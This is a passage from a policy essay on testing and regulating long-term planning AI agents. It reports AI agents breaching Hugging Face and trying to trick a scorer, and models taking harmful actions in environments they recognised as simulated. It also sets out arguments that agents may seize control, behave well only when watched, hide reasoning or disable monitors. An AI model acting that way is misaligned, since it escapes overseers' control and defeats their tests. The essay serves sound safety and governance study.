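- state in every prompt which targets and actions the model may and may not use;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end any run that goes out of scope.

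Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access." If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction is still a clear rule, but the statement becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the websites it finds are fake.

AISI will now require its staff to justify internet access in cyber tests instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing live monitoring, adding checks to confirm that agents can solve each task as intended, and reviewing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. OpenAI is adding independent layers of isolation and extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action, and expects them to pause the activity if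 they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the outside investigators did not check that claim.

These measures are voluntary. Anthropic can enforce its conditions on outside evaluators by denying them access, but evaluators have no similar power over Anthropic's own tests. Companies also largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to investigate when something goes wrong. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight-week investigation of its incidents, and AISI also intends to have METR review its case.

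Tighter containment makes tests safer but can make them less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. Without internet access, an agent may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it, so the evaluator would have to supply the tools in advance or build a convincing copy of the relevant websites. Tests with explicit limits in the prompt can show that an agent follows clear rules, but not what it would do if a customer forgot to give any.

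The halt also exposed a practical problem with the duty to use outside evaluators. A signatory of the Code that suspends outside cyber tests shortly before releasing a more capable model still needs an outside evaluator for cyber offence. Neither of the Code's exemptions covers a self-imposed suspension, so the company would have to postpone the release until testing could resume.

Even when testing goes ahead, the new precautions take time. Anthropic recommends that evaluators test their environment at length before they begin, especially if they plan hundreds or thousands of runs. An evaluator with only a few days, as AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, would have to prepare its environment before the model arrived and then still check whether that model could escape it.

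## Whether tests can govern agents that plan over long periods

The incidents of 2026 led companies to run their tests more carefully. But Cohen, Kolt and colleagues had already argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that some agents that plan over long periods would defeat even a well-run test. The paper, whose co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that governments stop developers from building such agents beyond a certain level of ability, instead of letting them build one and test it afterwards.

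### The argument step by step

The article concerns long-term planning agents, which it defines as algorithms that are designed to make plans and that prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. Cohen explained in a September 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast that the central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can over a long time.

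The argument has five steps:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent of this kind will be very good at getting reward.
2. People can withhold its reward or switch it off, so it can expect more reward if it takes control away from them. A planner with a different long-term goal has a similar reason to prevent interruptions.
3. If the agent has an opportunity to take control, it will probably use it.
4. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency. An agent that knows people are watching and can stop it has a reason to behave well. If they can't stop it, the test itself is dangerous.
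5. Developers should therefore not build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The length of the period matters to the second step. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day it keeps running, and its owners have a 0.1% chance of switching it off on any given day. It could try to take control, which would secure all the points for the period if it succeeded and end its run if it failed. Over ten days, the agent can expect about 9.9 points without trying, so an attempt raises its expected score only if the chance of success is more than 99%. Over 1,000 days, it can expect about 632 points without trying, so the chance of success only has to be above about 63%.

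The second and third steps draw on an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The paper assumes that the agent forms and checks hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It also assumes that the agent could gain control through some course of action, that experimenting with its own reward signal does not have extreme drawbacks, and that the agent does not rule out in advance that interfering with this signal would bring it high reward.

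The assumption about interfering with the reward signal is the easiest to dispute. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they asked for, so intelligence does not by itself make someone want to control their own rewards. Cohen answers that reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whatever earns reward, and that an agent that considers different possibilities for what that might be will do better in a complicated world. This is plausible for an agent that chooses its actions by predicting reward, but less clear for one whose training has only left it with habits that used to earn reward.

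Cohen accepts that harmless long-term planners could exist, but claims that nobody yet knows how to build one that could escape human control but would not. In much of his work, he looks for designs that break the assumptions, "with some success", according to his profile on the website of Bengio's non-profit (LawZero's *Michael Cohen*). One design puts the agent in a sealed room with a person and has it pursue only reward from the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so the agent gains nothing from influencing the world outside. But such an agent could not trade, send emails or do most of the other work companies want from agents.

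### Deceiving the agent

To find out whether an agent would take over a company's servers, a tester could give it a convincing copy of them. The agent would then seem able to reveal its intentions without doing harm. Cohen thinks this will work only until an agent can tell the copy from the real servers. Even if researchers spent years showing that the method works on the best agents of the day, their results would not apply to the first agent that recognised the copy.

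The results from 2026 support part of Cohen's argument, since some newer models show more signs of recognising tests. But the models in Anthropic's replication did not use that ability as the argument predicts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, whereas an agent trying to pass the test would have held back. These results do not refute Cohen's warning, because it concerns more advanced agents.

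### The number of runs needed

Simple statistics can show how much evaluation awareness weakens a test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share *p* of the runs it believes are real, and recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves well in those. The chance of seeing misconduct in any one test is then *p*(1 − *r*), and the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

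With misconduct in 1% of runs, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once is:

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Chance of misconduct per test | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 299 |
| 20.6%, the rate Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 | 0.794% | 376 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

Moderate recognition is therefore only a small problem, but at 95% the added testing time becomes serious. With eight-hour runs on 50 copies of the model, 299 runs take two days and 5,990 take about 40, which is longer than the Code's example of 20 business days.

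Evaluators also have to know how often the agent recognises tests, which its written reasoning may understate. An evaluator who believed the recognition rate was 50% would plan 598 runs. If the true rate were 95%, those runs would have only about a 26% chance of revealing the misconduct. A clean result would also be weaker evidence. After 299 runs without misconduct, an evaluator can normally be fairly confident that misconduct occurs in no more than 1% of real runs. If the agent recognised 95% of the tests, the same result would be compatible with misconduct in up to 20% of real runs.

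The calculation assumes that misconduct is random and that one run does not affect another. A long-term planner might instead wait for a particular opportunity, such as access to a real payment system or a weekend with few staff on duty. It would then never misbehave in a test without that opportunity, even if it did not know it was being tested. Repeating the same test would not reveal the misconduct, but a wider range of tests might.

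### Whether today's models are planners of this kind

One objection is that current models may not pursue goals over a long period. Cohen called the language models of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and got most of their ability from imitating human text. He considers pure imitation much safer, because a system that copies what people write won't pursue a goal much more effectively than the people it copies.

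Developers have since moved further from imitation. The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* called the use of reinforcement learning to increase ability concerning, though its author had found few credible reports of how companies trained their newest models. By July 2026, OpenAI had a model trained specifically for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

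The Hugging Face attack also resembles the behavior the argument describes in one respect. If the agents mainly wanted to trick the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues concluded, they were trying on a small scale to interfere with the source of a reward. But they were trying to succeed at their current tasks, and nothing in the investigation suggests they wanted to protect their scores for years to come. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents.

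The objection still holds for the models tested so far, though it is weaker than it was in 2024. It also reveals a problem for any law based on the definition, because a company could say it designed its model to be a helpful assistant and that any long-term planning was an accident of training. A regulator would then have to decide whether "designed" refers to what the company intended or what its training method rewarded.

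### Testing ability instead of intention

Tests may still establish what an agent cannot do. If a model can't break out of its test environment even with good tools and extra training, its intentions matter less for the time being. Rules can therefore be based on a model's abilities, without anyone having to discover its intentions. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the developer needs time to prepare the safeguards. The Code's tiers for the four specified risks work in much the same way.

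The approach has limits, some of which are particularly relevant to agents. A model might hide its ability, although fine-tuning makes this harder. Its ability can also grow after the test. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that adding tools and other supporting software could introduce dangerous abilities. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adds that several models together might cause a catastrophe, so a limit on what one agent can do may not hold for 1,200 agents that share what they learn.

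Once a model reaches the threshold, it also needs a safeguard. For a model that could help a novice build a weapon, this might be a filter on dangerous answers, but Cohen believes nobody has an adequate safeguard for an agent able to escape human control. Ability tests can therefore postpone his conclusion by showing that a particular agent is still too weak to be dangerous, but regulators can't use them to determine which stronger agents are safe.

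### Looking inside the model

An agent's internal calculations might reveal deception even if it behaves perfectly in every test. This is the most direct reply to the fourth step, which concerns what testers can learn from behaviour.

OpenAI already monitors models using classifiers that inspect their activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

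False alarms limit what evaluators can prove with such a detector. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves deception, and a detector flags 90% of deceptive runs and 1% of honest ones. In a million runs it would flag 900 deceptive runs and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. The detector would be accurate enough for choosing which runs a person should read, but much too inaccurate for deciding whether to ban a model.

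Researchers also need known examples of deception to check a detector, and most of their examples come from models they trained to deceive. A detector that works on those models may fail on an agent that started deceiving on its own. Access to internals therefore weakens Cohen's argument but does not refute it, and developers would need much better detectors before they could rely on one for an agent they could not contain.

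### A ban and control of resources

Cohen and colleagues propose a ban combined with mandatory reporting and controls on production. A regulator would list abilities that could let an agent escape control, estimate the resources and training methods needed to produce them, and prohibit long-term planners built with that level of resources. The ban would apply even if an agent had not failed a test. In the podcast, Cohen suggested training computation as a crude measure. Systems trained with less than a certain amount would be exempt, as would systems that only imitate human behaviour.

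Counting computing power avoids the problem of testing, because a regulator can do it before an agent exists. But a limit on computing power would also ban some harmless agents. Cohen accepts this and thinks better science could reduce the number later. The number also depends on the threshold, which he left open. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would catch many commercial models if their training counted as long-term planning, but he mentioned that the right figure might be closer to 10³⁰.

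In a direct reply, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research (2025) finds the case against building such agents compelling but considers training computation the wrong measure. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of a model's parameters times the number of tokens in its training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The figure stays the same whether someone asks the model for one quick answer or uses it to search through thousands of possible plans.

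Osogami also explains why regulators can't simply add the computation a model uses while running. Several copies can share the work, an agent can store its conclusions and reuse them, and a developer can train the results of a long search back into the model, which then needs little computation to repeat them. His criticism is sound, but it addresses only part of Cohen's proposal, which also refers to abilities and training methods. Osogami himself would keep training computation as one part of a wider system.

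A ban faces legal and political obstacles too. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the risk that American courts would strike down rules requiring approval for AI models, on grounds such as freedom of speech and the limits of agencies' powers. A case in Florida may soon provide some evidence of how courts would rule. The state's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, and some commentators doubt that the request is compatible with the First Amendment, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

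The essay *Radical Optionality* instead recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the information, skills and legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This approach would avoid banning useful agents based on a theory. But it depends on the need becoming clear while governments can still act, and an agent that hid its intentions until it could succeed would give no such warning. Reporting duties would help under either policy, since they would tell a government who was training what. Cohen suggested more transparency about companies' safety tests, along with export controls on hardware, as interim steps if a ban proved politically impossible.

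### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami would regulate what an agent does instead of how its developer built it. Before using an agent, a company would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the longest sequence of actions it may carry out before a person intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The list would exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, and the limit on sequence length would address harmless actions that could become dangerous in combination.

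In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. A company with good evidence for 99 actions could move to 100, collect more evidence, and then move to 101. In practice, the company would need larger steps, or a broader definition of which sequences are similar, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. If an agent can choose from 20 actions at each step, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions and 64 million of six.

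In the Mythos 5 incident, a limit of 100 actions would have brought in a person about 18 times during a run of almost 1,900 actions. The first intervention might have been the most useful, because early in the run the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take before a person must intervene has weaknesses. Publishing a malicious software package counts the same as opening a file. A limit of 100 actions for each of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test would have allowed 120,000 actions before anyone had to intervene, so Osogami proposes counting a group's connected actions together. He has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. The intervention also has to be a real check, but people who supervise AI tend to approve most of what they see.

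A more basic problem is that the evidence for each step comes from watching the agent, and Cohen and colleagues distrust that kind of evidence. An agent that planned to misbehave at action 101 would have a clean record through action 100. Osogami notes that an agent might behave well until a set date, but his rule for extending the limit does not protect against this. He also suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down. A separate program that cuts off the agent's access would be safer, since the agents that most need a limit also have the most reason to get around it.

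Still, a regulator could start using this approach now. It requires no theory of the agent's goals, and even an agent with bad intentions can do less in 100 actions than in 100,000. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research, and it works better for limiting damage than for proving that an agent is safe.

### Checks during training and before internal use

An assessment just before release may come too late, because an agent capable of escaping control could do so earlier. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on frontier models in internal use and on its largest reinforcement learning runs because it considered these its highest-risk work. That month it also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

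OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. During training it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is well behaved. Relying on containment first makes sense if Cohen is right about tests of intention, since containment does not depend on the agent's good behaviour.

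A regulator could check when each review took place, what access the model had before it, and whether the attempts to break out succeeded. It could also require tests that last as long as real use. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that tests are most useful when they match the length of real tasks. The main weakness is that a model keeps changing during training, so it may gain a new ability the week after a review. A team of models failing to escape also doesn't prove that escape is impossible, because a stronger successor might find a way out or a model might have failed on purpose.

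A rule requiring such reviews must also define what it covers before there is a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. An inspector could then examine a company's training and internal use as a whole, without establishing whether an unfinished model met a legal definition. However, such a rule could miss a small company that built a dangerous agent cheaply.

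### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. The developer has to present the whole argument, not just test scores, so a reader can see which parts depend on a test the agent might recognise.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities appear at each level and make a safety case harder to argue than it is for an aircraft. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises tests and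 set a level at which work stops. They also recommend that automatic graders not see a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it, and that records of agents' actions be impossible to alter.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the procedure has several internal checks. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company publishes its findings after a serious incident.

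A limit on how often a model recognizes that it is being tested is a sensible addition, because the number of runs needed rises steeply when that rate is high. But the limit works only if the company can measure recognition, and a model that stopped mentioning its suspicions would appear to recognize tests less often, whether or not it did.

For a long-term planner, a safety case would need to show that the agent can't escape, would not try, or would be caught in time if it did. Behavioural tests are weakest at showing that it would not try. Apollo Research's outside assessment at OpenAI has a similar structure. It will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind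 it. The claim about detection supports the one about internal use, because finding no attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them.

Combining safeguards can also reduce risk less than it appears to. If containment fails once in 100 attempts and monitoring misses one attempt in 100, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts only if the failures are independent. An agent that waited until the monitor was switched off, or disabled it first, could raise the rate to nearly one in 100.

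Mowshowitz thinks that companies that fully implemented the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice but would still not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting blocked attempts is especially useful for agents, because they are among the few kinds of evidence about an agent's intentions that can be gathered without letting it succeed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also criticize the foundations of existing safety cases for frontier AI, drawing on the longer experience of other industries and using deceptive models as a test case.

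OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, although the company said in November that it had begun using safety cases. They also let OpenAI judge its own safety case. An outside regulator could ask for the safety case and the dissent, check whether the evidence supports each claim, and verify that the people with vetoes were free to use them, but it would have no agreed standard for how strong the case must be. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits that developers could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the evidence needed to pass the check. One suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would also be a poor guide to how well it plans.

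### A safer kind of system

Some of the same researchers would rather avoid the problem by building an AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. A company could ask it whether a plan was dangerous and leave people to act on the answer. If it worked, a ban on long-term planners would mean giving up much less, because researchers could still have a very capable system. A regulator would have to make sure nobody turned it into an agent by connecting its predictions to tools and telling it to carry out the best plan.

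### Which existing duties come early enough

European and American rules contain no special category for long-term planners, but several duties already apply to them:

| Duty | When it applies | What it can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission under the AI Act | Sometimes during training | Reveal that a very large model exists | Says nothing about planning |
| Lighter tests under the Code | During development | Show that abilities are growing | Need not meet the Code's full standard |
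| Full assessment under the Code | Before placing on the market | Examine loss of control, normally with an outside evaluator | Internal use may have started |
| Summaries on internal use under SB 53 | Normally every three months | Tell officials about risks the company assessed | May arrive weeks after use begins |
| Human oversight under Article 14 | When a high-risk system is in use | Let someone stop an agent | Excludes many agents and comes after release |

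The Code comes closest to what the argument requires, because its duty not to proceed covers development as well as release, so it could in principle stop a dangerous agent before it was finished. But the company decides for itself whether to stop, largely on the basis of tests that the agent may recognise as tests, and the AI Office normally sees its reasons only at release.

Companies may also interpret their pre-release duties narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the European and Californian rules. It applies its risk assessment to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from models evading oversight. METR's published template for such frameworks is broader, covering models a company develops or uses, whether or not it sells them, and including separate reports on the risks of internal use.

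A signatory could close much of the gap by promising in its framework to assess the risk of losing control of a new model before staff first give it access to tools. California could then fine a large developer for breaking that promise, even if the model never went on sale.
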